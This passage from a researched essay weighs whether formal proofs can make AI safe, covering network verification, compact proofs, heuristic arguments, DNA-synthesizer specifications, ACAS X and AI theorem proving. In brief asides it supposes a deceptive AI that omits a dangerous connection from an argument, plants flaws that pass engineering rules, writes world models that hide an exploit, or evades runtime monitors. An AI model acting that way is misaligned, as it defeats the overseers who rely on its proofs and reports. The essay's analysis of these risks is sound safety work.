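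*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows why brute force can't cover all text. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. A verifier therefore has to exploit some structure, either in the set of texts or inside the model. *BlockCert* (2025) works inside the model, replacing parts of a transformer with simpler versions. It uses a theorem in Lean to add up the resulting errors, but it measures those errors on test prompts. It explicitly disclaims any guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

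One benchmark in the competition is closer to a safety property that people want. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks, so the benchmark uses a small network trained to recognize that question. Another program converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier then proves that the network gives the right answer at every point in a box that contains a question and many rewordings of it. This is useful for a filter in front of a chatbot. But the network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the program that produces the 30 numbers, rewordings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply.

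Proofs about networks are most useful when the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. A small network that ran the tank's valve from a single gauge reading would be easy to verify. Several benchmarks are of this kind. One involves checking whether a network of a few thousand parameters correctly certifies that a controlled machine will stay safe, for every state within a bounded range. The benchmark builds the machine's equations of motion into the network, so the proof covers physical behavior to the extent that those equations are accurate. Another involves checking whether a network that plans the operation of a power grid stays close to the grid's physical limits when demand varies. Proofs about such systems are both possible and useful, and Ammann recommends formal methods for systems of this kind.

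### Compact proofs

Verification doesn't require knowing how a network arrives at its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether that knowledge would help. They used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, to prove something about all inputs at once.

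Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer and, going by its dimensions, about 8,300 parameters. On average the models were right 99.92 percent of the time. The researchers sought to prove a lower bound on this accuracy.

The simplest proof is to run the model on all $64^4$ sequences, almost 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but adding a fifth number to each sequence would make the proof more than 64 times as long.

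To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined how the models work internally. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers to the output according to their weights. Because the result is a weighted average, the smaller numbers interfere most when they are all copies of whichever one interferes most. The proof therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), which cuts the work by a factor of about four million.

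Proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter still, but they guarantee less:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the model's internal calculations | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

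The algebraic trick in the third proof corrects an error like the one in the two-neuron example. A proof that finds the worst case of each part of a sum separately may give the same quantity two different values at once. The trick moves most of what depends on that quantity into one part, so the bound loses much less precision.

The bounds loosen because the explanation is incomplete. The attention weights, for instance, depend almost entirely on the size of each number, but there are also small effects that look like noise. A proof can't ignore these effects, so it has to allow for the most harmful way they could combine. Gross and colleagues found that when they simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such noise stays small.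 This is a serious problem for larger models, which have many more layers in which worst-case errors can accumulate.

Even a good accuracy bound would give limited protection against an adversary. A guarantee of 95.3 percent allows nearly 800,000 wrong sequences without identifying them, and an attacker would search for them. Gross and colleagues note that the same kind of theorem could bound any behavior that has a formal score. For a rare catastrophe, though, the bound would have to be extremely tight.

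Later work has found a more modest use for the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with two attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. Under the smallest shifts, they could certify where one head directs its attention in all 60 test sentences, but could do this for the other head in only one. Such results help researchers decide which findings to trust, but they don't establish that the model is safe.

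### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect proofs to scale. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in 2024 that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, though he saw compact proofs as a useful step toward an alternative, *heuristic arguments*. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, had described this alternative. A heuristic argument is a formal estimate that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then adjusts for it.

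We can estimate how often $y$ exceeds 1 in the two-neuron network when $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs 0 half the time and otherwise a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the neurons were independent, both outputs would be positive a quarter of the time, and their sum would exceed 1 in half of those cases, so the first estimate is one in eight. But the neurons receive opposite inputs, so their outputs can never both be positive. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to zero.

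Suppose that 100 small errors, each between −0.01 and 0.01, add up in a network's output. A proof has to allow for a total error as large as 1. If the errors are unrelated and average out to zero, the total will typically be 0.1 or less. A heuristic argument may use the smaller figure until someone finds a reason for the errors to share the same sign, so it avoids the problem that made the shortest compact proofs weak.

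But it can also understate the risk. If both neurons received $x$ instead of opposite inputs, the first estimate would still be one in eight, while the true figure would be one in four. The loose bound of 2 could only overestimate. This matters most when the argument comes from an AI that people don't trust. A checker can reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but an AI could offer a heuristic argument in which every step is correct and leave out the one connection that makes the network dangerous. Heuristic arguments are easier to produce than proofs, but they offer less protection against a deceptive system.

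ARC's newest result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). (An MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers.) The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Wu and colleagues instead describe the input distribution and work out how each layer changes that description, which consists of averages, correlations between pairs of neurons, and finer corrections. The method resembles the bounding step of a verifier, but it carries typical values forward instead of worst cases.

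On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer, which matters for safety because sampling needs about a billion runs to find even one instance of a one-in-a-billion failure. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on such estimates could greatly reduce the risk of rare catastrophes.

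However, the networks in this experiment were untrained and had random weights. Training creates connections between neurons that a random network lacks, and a heuristic argument goes wrong when it misses them. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues mention that one exists for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, but nobody has one for the requests that people send to a chatbot. The result supports ARC's view that estimates can beat sampling, but it does not show whether they can for a network anyone would deploy.

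### Taking the algorithm out of the network

Tegmark would avoid proving anything about the network, since he and Omohundro want the finished program to be ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI* he describes training a network on a task, having an AI work out what algorithm the network has learned, rewriting that algorithm as code, and proving that the code is correct.

In his example, he and Ziming Liu trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that does the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

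This removes the difficulty that made the shortest compact proofs fail. The leftover noise stays in the network, and the code has to meet the specification but doesn't have to match the network exactly. The result is also stronger than an accuracy bound, since the program is right every time.

Proving extracted code correct requires a specification, and addition has an unusually simple one. Nobody can write down what correct code for recognizing a pedestrian would do. The best available claim would be that the code behaves like the network, and proving that would require verifying the network itself. Where a good specification does exist, an AI may be able to write the program without training a network first. Extraction is therefore most valuable for problems in which people can state what counts as a solution but don't know a method for finding one, such as keeping a complicated power grid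 within its limits at low cost.

The addition network was also tiny. Gross and colleagues say that related work on extracting programs deals with recurrent networks that keep only two numbers in memory, and they regard even their own 8,300-parameter transformers as significantly larger. Tegmark thinks size matters less than it seems. He expects that the vast majority of a language model's parameters store facts, which people could separate from a much smaller set of algorithms that need proofs. But stored facts can be dangerous too, since a perfectly verified lookup program will still return the recipe for a nerve agent if the recipe is in the database.

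### Who still disagrees

Hatfield-Dodds says that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about." That is too sweeping for small controllers, and Zhang and colleagues have shown that people can make rigorous claims about parts of GPT-2. But nothing in the recent work contradicts him about the case he has in mind, which is proving a safety property that matters for a model with billions of parameters.

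Ammann's reply that GSAI doesn't try to prove things about large networks holds for the AI that makes the proposals. But the proof may still involve networks, because she allows small ones in the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that use networks to connect concepts such as "person" to sensor data. If a guarantee depends on such a network, somebody has to verify the network or assume without proof that it works correctly. Today's verifiers may be good enough for a small network with a clear specification. For a network that recognizes people, the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle than the network's size.

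The main participants, including Tegmark and Omohundro, largely agree that nobody will soon prove a large language model harmless by analyzing its weights. They still disagree about whether the useful part of a large network has a short description. Tegmark's plan needs one, because otherwise there is no manageable program to extract. Gross and colleagues found one for a model that picks the largest of four numbers, but even there, the parts of the network that the description didn't capture weakened the shortest proofs. ARC is betting that such parts will never have a short explanation, and that people will have to estimate their effects without one.

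## Whether the world and the meaning of harm can be modeled well enough

Even a complete proof about a network's weights would cover only the network's outputs. Guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) is meant to cover the consequences of those outputs, so its proofs can be no more reliable than someone's description of the world and definition of harm.

The two sides have debated this question mostly through one example, the DNA synthesizer, a machine that builds DNA to order. Omohundro says many suppliers sell synthesizers for a few thousand dollars with no control over what they make, even though the full genetic sequence of smallpox is known. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that synthesizers should not operate without a proof of safety, but readers have interpreted "safety" in very different ways.

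### Three specifications for a DNA synthesizer

Dickson took the requirement to be that nothing the machine makes can harm a human being. He thinks a proof would need simulations of entire human bodies, with about 36 trillion cells each, running for years of simulated time. Collecting the starting data would itself be a large undertaking. Google scientists' map of a cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, one brain would need 1.4 billion terabytes, and the theorem would have to hold for everyone's brain. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what about 40 percent of human RNA does.

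Proving that something is harmless would require a definition of "harm" as well as better biology. A live vaccine infects cells and may cause a fever, and chemotherapy deliberately poisons the patient. One skeptical commenter pointed out that to say what is toxic, you have to know which changes to their bodies people do and don't want.

Ammann answers Dickson with a narrower specification in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that guaranteeing a virus won't infect a person requires only modeling a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometers in radius, not predicting how often the patient will cough. One would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and use the model to see whether the viral protein can get the virus inside. If no pair allows entry, she concludes, the virus isn't virulent.

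Omohundro's specification requires that the machine provably make nothing without a valid signature. A biosafety board or a government database signs the sequences it considers safe, so the specification itself doesn't mention biology.

| Specification | What people must model | Can they prove it? | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sequence harms a human (Dickson's reading) | Bodies, their surroundings, and what counts as harm | Not in the foreseeable future | Damage to crops, livestock and wild species |
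| No viral protein enables entry into human cells (Ammann) | How viral proteins interact with the cell surface | Not yet | Toxins, bacteria, viruses of other species, and entry routes outside the model |
| No sequence without an authorized signature (Omohundro) | The machine's electronics and plumbing, its secret keys, and the attacker | Mostly, for the software; physical tampering is harder | Sequences the board signs by mistake, approved pieces that someone joins into something dangerous, and machines without the lock |

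The signature rule is by far the easiest to prove, but if the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. A board that judges each DNA fragment separately might also miss the danger of joining them, which is a realistic worry. Dickson's essay cites a paper in which researchers built an infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company.

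Still, the signature rule would stop a rogue AI, or a person advised by an AI, from using a locked synthesizer to make a sequence that no board has seen. The rule doesn't provide what Dickson thought he had been promised, though his impossibility argument doesn't apply to it.

### Checking the protein test against virology

Ammann's specification is the most interesting of the three because it concerns biology but avoids simulating a body. It would need less computation than one might expect, because smallpox has about 200 proteins and human cells display roughly 3,000 kinds of protein on their surfaces, which makes about 600,000 pairs.

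But known viruses break the model in several ways:

- Influenza attaches to sialic acid, which is a sugar. A model that contained only proteins would have nothing for the virus to hold on to.
- HIV normally needs two human proteins in turn, CD4 and then a second receptor. A test that asked whether any single pair is enough for entry could pass it. (A test that flagged any binding at all would catch it.)
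- Ebola needs a protein called NPC1, as Jan Carette and colleagues showed in 2011. NPC1 sits in the membranes of compartments inside the cell, so a patch of the outer membrane doesn't include it.
- Dengue virus can get into some immune cells while coated in the patient's own antibodies. The antibody provides the attachment, and it belongs to neither list of proteins.

So "not virulent" doesn't follow from the test as Ammann describes it. She could fix each failure by adding sugars, internal membranes, antibodies and combinations of proteins to the test. Allowing for two human proteins at a time raises the count from 600,000 to about 900 million. The test would also become stricter, because it would reject the many harmless proteins that bind to sialic acid, a sugar found on nearly all human cells.

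The larger difficulty is deciding whether each pair fits together. Programs such as AlphaFold predict how proteins fit together, often very well, but they aren't guaranteed to catch every real fit. One miss is enough to make the theorem false, and someone designing a virus would be looking for one.

Ammann acknowledges that the plan is beyond current capabilities, and she doesn't rely on the test alone. In her sketch, people would use the test to tag DNA fragments that might help a virus enter cells, and develop an antibody against each one. DNA synthesizers would not make fragments for which no antibody works. Public-health agencies would watch for the other fragments by sequencing genetic material from the environment, and clinics would make the matching antibody if a threat appeared. This would be a useful defense even if the test missed some viruses, but the protection would then come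 from surveillance and medicine as much as from proof.

### Overapproximation, and what it refuses

Ammann's general answer to the objection that the model will be wrong is sound overapproximation, which means using a model whose range of possible outcomes is sure to include the real one. For example, a model that only predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right if the real temperature is 31, even though it could not have predicted 31. Such a model doesn't need complete data about starting conditions, and the lack of that data was one of Dickson's main objections.

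However, the verifier rejects safe actions along with dangerous ones. Ammann concedes that her virus test would rule out some helpful gene therapies, many of which use a modified virus that must enter the patient's cells to deliver a gene. Omohundro's signature rule would block even more, since it treats every unsigned sequence as dangerous. A piece of DNA 100 bases long has $4^{100}$ possible sequences, about $10^{60}$, and no board will ever sign more than a tiny fraction of them. The rule would hardly affect a hospital that orders the same test kit every week, but a laboratory that invents new proteins would constantly be waiting for the board to sign new sequences.

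In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. A model that allows everything to happen is sound but vacuous, because a verifier using it would approve nothing.

His claim is too sweeping if he means all physical systems. Ammann's stronger examples are systems like the electrical grid, where engineers have good upper limits on demand and can still deliver power after allowing for them. But one of her examples supports him. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest thing to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball. The team replaced the rubber with a simpler model that had three extra springs, and the robot went on to win 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners but none of the advanced players. Ammann offers this as evidence that a good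 abstraction can leave out microscopic detail, but she notes that this one has no certified limit on its error. That makes it a good approximation but not a sound overapproximation, which is acceptable in table tennis because the worst outcome is a lost point.

### Can physics supply the model?

Omohundro thinks people already have the foundation for such models. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics fully accounts for everyday matter at energies below about $10^{11}$ electron volts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts. Omohundro describes engineers' models of fluids, metals and circuits as a stack in which each layer rests on the one below. He expects AI to translate the whole stack into a language such as Lean.

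Another commenter objected that the layers don't connect like this. Engineers use different simplifications for optical fiber and friction, and they usually take the numbers from experiments instead of deriving them from the layer below. He argued that someone who knew all of quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea that it forms a dense crystal called Ice VII under pressure. Engineers cope by building things much stronger than they need to be, which reduces the effects they can't model. A third commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended the physics at length but said he probably agreed about formal verification.

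The objection seems right about proof. True laws of physics don't give a sound model of a bacterium unless somebody bounds the error at every step between the two. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede, in a footnote that Dickson quotes, that a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine.

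However, Omohundro has a good answer to the narrower claim that prediction requires simulation. Take a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at distance $x$ from its resting point and moving at speed $v$. Without friction, its energy never changes:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2.$$

The first term can't be negative, so $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \le E$, and therefore

$$|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$$

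at every future time. Nobody has to simulate a single swing. Friction only removes energy, so the limit survives it, but a passer-by who pushes the weight can break it. Proofs about physical machines often work like this, by finding a quantity that can't grow. The commenter who had asked Omohundro about the human brain doubted that a complex neural network has any such convenient quantity. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail and said that people can still constrain what they do.

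### What the ACAS X proof covered

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is the best test of these ideas on a real machine. When another plane comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It picks the instruction from a large table that engineers computed in advance by weighing the risk of collision against needless alarms.

Jeannin and colleagues worked out, for each instruction ACAS X can give, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys it will avoid the other plane, and they proved with a theorem prover that these sets are correct. "Avoid" means that the planes never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They did not prove that flying with ACAS X is safe, and when they compared its table with the proven sets, they found situations that were outside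 the set for the instruction given. They and the developers could examine those cases further, partly by simulation.

The model overapproximates the pilot's behavior by allowing any climb that accelerates at least as hard as a stated minimum until the plane reaches the required speed, rather than one exact curve. The theorem therefore covers both gentle and abrupt pilots, but it still assumes that the pilot obeys, the plane works, and the other aircraft continues in a straight line at constant speed.

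Suppose two planes at the same height are 20 seconds from meeting, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the plane reaches that speed in about three seconds. If the other plane stays level, the climbing plane is about 460 feet above it when the two would have met. If the other plane starts the same climb at the same moment, they are still at the same height.

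A proof that a collision-avoidance system keeps planes apart can be valid and planes can still collide, if the proof assumes that pilots follow the system's instructions and they don't. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the collision-avoidance system that preceded ACAS X told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed him. Both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people.

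A skeptic can therefore correctly object that the theorem left out what actually kills people, and an advocate can correctly reply that the project found bad advice in an important safety system before most airliners carried the system. The commenter who called this level of verification mature technology was right about the method, but the project's main practical result was a list of places for engineers to recheck.

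### What a doubtful model does to a guarantee

Doubt about the model puts a floor under any guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the probability of harm is at most $\epsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the probability that the model is wrong. Harm can happen in only two ways, with the model right or with the model wrong, so

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, model right}) + P(\text{harm, model wrong}) \le \epsilon + \delta.$$

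The first part is at most $\epsilon$ because of the proof. The second is at most $\delta$ because harm and a wrong model can't occur together more often than the model is wrong.

If $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee is a risk of at most 0.050001. A proof a thousand times tighter would lower this limit to 0.050000001, an improvement too small to justify the work. Reducing $\delta$, the doubt about the model, from 0.05 to 0.04 would lower the limit by 0.01, ten thousand times as much as eliminating $\epsilon$. Hatfield-Dodds has this case in mind when he asks people to do threat modeling instead.

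But the same formula shows when a proof is worth having. If the best available tests could only limit the risk under the model to 20 percent, the limit on total risk would be 25 percent, and a proof would lower it to about 5 percent. Lowering $\epsilon$ reduces the total substantially until $\epsilon$ is well below $\delta$, after which further reductions make little difference.

The bound is also pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If harm follows in a fraction $h$ of the cases where the model is wrong, the bound becomes $\epsilon + \delta h$. An advocate of proofs can try to lower all three numbers. Overapproximation lowers $\delta$, since a model that allows more possible outcomes is less often wrong, but it also makes the system refuse more actions.

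People have to estimate $\delta$ from experiments and experience because no proof supplies it. An intelligent adversary does most of its damage by making that estimate unreliable.

### Bridge rules under adversarial search

Omohundro defended engineering models by noting that engineers follow written rules to build bridges, and that the world's five million bridges rarely fall down. He suggested encoding the rules in Lean, so that an AI could design a bridge and supply a proof that the design follows them.

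The commenter who had questioned the stack of physical models replied that the rules are "absolutely not robust to adversarial optimization." The rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted the bridge to have a particular weakness could search for a design that has it and still satisfies every rule.

Suppose that one in a million designs that follow the rules has a fatal flaw the rules don't mention. Honest engineers who design 10,000 bridges have about a 1 percent chance of ever producing one. An adversarial program that searches 100 million designs will find about a hundred, and it needs only one. A $\delta$ estimated from the record of honest engineers therefore doesn't measure the risk from the adversary, even though both follow the same rules.

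Engineers acting in good faith also sometimes leave dangerous gaps in their models. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady push and had not considered that it could make the deck twist further with every swing.

Omohundro then clarified that he was only answering Dickson's claim that formal methods give rough approximations over short periods. He agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He proposes describing everything an adversary of a given class can do, then ruling out those actions region by region until none is left. This is at least a well-defined task for a lock or a chip, but a model of a bridge would have to include failures that its designers might not foresee, such as the wind-driven oscillations that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

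Specifications also have gaps. The commenter who doubted that anyone could prove a program harmless to every old database server on the internet noted that forbidding the program to affect anything at all would make it useless. He thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless poses the same problem but is much murkier, since the proof would have to cover every indirect effect the sequence might have on a body.

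For speech, it is unclear even which effects a proof would have to cover. Dickson asks what it would take to prove that a chatbot never misinforms. A user may post its answer online or put it in a political speech, so the developer doesn't know whose mind to model. A specification requiring every statement to be true would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

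Ammann replies that GSAI doesn't need to specify what people want, or even safety in general. A specification can list particular states that the system must never enter, with good performance treated as a separate requirement. She would use narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that its writers notice what they forgot. These methods help with a power grid, where engineers know which voltages are dangerous, but they don't produce a list of forbidden states for misinformation, and Ammann doesn't claim that they would.

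### Rowhammer as evidence for both sides

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the Rowhammer attack to explain why they don't ask for proofs. They imagine a proof, based on the circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that a program can't change a certain memory cell. An attacker can still change the cell without writing to it, by repeatedly accessing its neighbors, even though every step of the proof is correct.

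Omohundro uses the same attack to argue for more formal proof. Hardware designers have responded with one patch after another, but he says the attackers are winning, so he wants a formal model of the chip's electrical behavior.

Both uses are fair, because they refer to different times. Before anyone knew about Rowhammer, a careful engineer would have assumed that memory cells don't disturb their neighbors, and a proof based on that assumption would have given false comfort. Overapproximation would have helped only if someone had thought to allow for the effect. Engineers could have allowed for any bit to flip at any moment, but then they could have proved almost nothing about a computer. After the discovery, they could model the effect and use proofs to rule it out.

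Rowhammer is good evidence that well-understood machines can have unmodeled physical behavior that an attacker can use. But people did come to understand this behavior, so it gives little reason to think modeling is hopeless. For superintelligence, the important question is how many such effects remain, and we can't infer that from the history of one attack. The manufactured product may also differ from the design that was modeled. Brendan (2022), in *A realistic view of formal verification*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggests that the relationship between a verified design and the manufactured object may be the subtler threat.

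### Monitors and backup controllers

If some doubt about the model is unavoidable, engineers can try to lower $h$ by making a wrong model less harmful, for example by adding a runtime monitor. Ammann combines a monitor with the *black-box simplex architecture*, which pairs an advanced controller that nobody understands with a simple backup that people trust.

The verifier lets the advanced controller act as long as the backup could still rescue the system after the next step or two. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. The verifier does not check whether the advanced controller will always behave well.

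For example, a car might be traveling at 20 meters per second with a backup controller that only brakes, slowing the car by 5 meters per second every second. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ meters to stop. The verifier checks ten times a second, and the car covers 2 meters between checks. If an obstacle is 50 meters ahead, the verifier lets the advanced controller continue, because the remaining 48 meters will still be enough to stop. At 41 meters, it switches to the backup, because only 39 meters would remain after another step. The car then stops one meter short of the obstacle. Repeating the check maintains the guarantee for the whole drive, although each check covers only the next step.

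This makes both the proof and the specification much easier, since "the car can still stop" is simpler than "the car drives safely". But the proof assumes a stopping distance of 40 meters, which depends on the road. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters, and the backup fails when it is needed. To prevent this, a monitor has to detect the ice while the car still has room to stop.

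The design also needs a safe state to fall back to. This is easy for a synthesizer, which can simply stop, but harder for an airliner in flight. A backup controller also can't recall a virus once it has left the laboratory.

GSAI's guarantee is conditional, so monitors are useful for checking that its assumptions still hold. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitors would be pointless alongside a real guarantee therefore fails against it. The proof also improves monitoring by listing the assumptions that matter. For example, if safety depends on a vehicle braking at 5 m/s² or more, engineers know to measure its braking.

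His complaint still has some force, because a monitor and backup can lower the limit more than any improvement to the proof could. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, if they prevent harm in nine out of ten cases of model failure, the limit falls from 0.050001 to 0.005001. The estimate of nine in ten comes from ordinary testing, the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

The figure may be far worse against an adversary, because an attacker who knows what the sensors measure will look for a failure they can't detect. For example, a monitor that checked for forbidden writes to memory would have detected none during a Rowhammer attack.

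### World models that AI helps to write

Most of this assumes that somebody has written the model. Ammann expects AI to help write it by drafting parts and showing its human authors cases where the model gives odd results. She doesn't want AI to write models unsupervised, since a hostile system could leave out the effect it planned to exploit.

She points to WorldCoder, a 2024 system in which a language model writes its world model as a Python program and revises it as it explores simple game worlds. In 2025 some of the same researchers published *PoE-World*, which builds a model of an Atari game from many small programs, each predicting one regularity. It handled Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People can read such programs, a clear advantage over a neural simulator. But the programs are fitted to what the system has observed, and nothing proves that they hold in situations it hasn't seen.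 On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, they belong near the middle, well below models proven to be sound abstractions of physics.

Work closer to verification starts from equations that people already trust. For example, a benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition has equations of motion built in. ARIA's programme is developing more general languages for models with several kinds of uncertainty, but Dalrymple says this work is still mostly theory.

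The recent work has therefore made models easier to write and inspect, but it gives no method for confirming that a model of an open, biological or social setting includes everything important.

### Tractability or utility?

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are mostly describing the same difficulty, although Dickson seems to be questioning whether proofs can be produced and Hatfield-Dodds whether they would be useful. Dickson says that nobody can model the worst threats, and Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem without solving it.

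The quantity $\delta$ links whether a proof would be useful to whether it can be produced. Nobody can produce a proof that uses a model with a small $\delta$ and a specification that covers the harm people fear. A proof based on whatever model is available can be produced, but the model's $\delta$ will be too large for the proof to reassure anyone. For the DNA synthesizer, a proof that no sequence harms a human would be very useful but is out of reach. It is feasible to prove that the machine makes no sequence without a signature, but that leaves the hardest judgment to a committee.

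The two words still aren't interchangeable everywhere. The signature rule also fails to protect people from synthesizers without the lock, and that limits only its usefulness, because a perfect model of the locked machine wouldn't change it. The difficulty of modeling also varies greatly by subject. People can often find a model of chips, brakes or power grids that is cautious enough to be sound but loose enough to be useful, provided they keep looking for physical effects the model misses, as earlier models missed Rowhammer. They can't yet do this for human bodies, and nobody has a plausible plan for doing it for human minds.

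## Whether AI makes proofs cheap soon enough

In a 2024 exchange, Dickson and Omohundro agreed that AI would get better at finding proofs but disagreed about what this would change. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, and he thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson expected that AI would not be a major help with modeling and specification until it reached superintelligence, which would be too late.

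Dickson reasoned that AGI, as most people define it, would be about as capable as a human expert. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and proof tools without coming close to the models that provably safe AI would need. He therefore doubted that many more expert-level workers would change much.

### Proofs for a few dollars

PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, written as Lean theorems. In 2025 Seed-Prover, a leading system, initially solved about 50 percent of them. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of 669, along with all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They used Fable 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model, without extra training. One AI agent directs the search and hands parts of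 the problem to other agents, which can do the same. Each agent reports back only what is useful, such as a lemma (a helper theorem) or a counterexample. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports proofs of all 672 problems at an average cost of $4.72 each. The result comes from a single run by the company that makes the tool.

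The experts Omohundro cited were about right. "PhD level" is vague, and the Putnam is for undergraduates, but Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem covers mathematics that few people with a PhD could follow. In both cases a proof was already known, so neither shows how well AI can prove new results. Ganguly and colleagues also can't rule out that their model's training data included solutions. That matters less for verification than for a contest, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where the idea came from.

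A separate tool recompiled every proof that Ganguly and colleagues count and confirmed that each used only permitted axioms and left the theorem statement unchanged. Readers must still take the total on trust until outsiders run the same check, and any such total depends on which axioms the rules permit. Lwin reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 100 out of 100 theorems from software projects, for $62 in total, but only 88 of those proofs count under a stricter rule. The other 12 depend on something the kernel hasn't checked, such as a gap in the project's existing proofs or the output of compiled code. Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also relied on trusting compiled code.

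### Vericoding

*Vericoding* means having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Rust (with a verification tool called Verus). In one task, the program has to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s. The specification requires that the output also contain only 0s and 1s, and that its value equal the sum of the inputs.

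The model receives the specification and returns code and a proof. If the proof checker finds errors, the model receives them and tries again. It gets five attempts on most tasks. A script also looks for cheating, such as a command that tells the checker to assume what the model was supposed to prove. A task counts as solved if the checker accepts the proof and the script finds no cheating.

In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates of 82 percent for Dafny, 44 percent for Rust and 27 percent for Lean. The paper has the same figures, but they count a task as solved if any one of nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse:

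| Language | At least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust with Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to build more of it.

Tegmark also said that success on an easier task had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. In that task, the model only adds the hints Dafny needs to verify existing code. The 68 percent was one model's score, but the 96 percent again combines several models' results. The best single model reached 89 percent, which is still a large gain.

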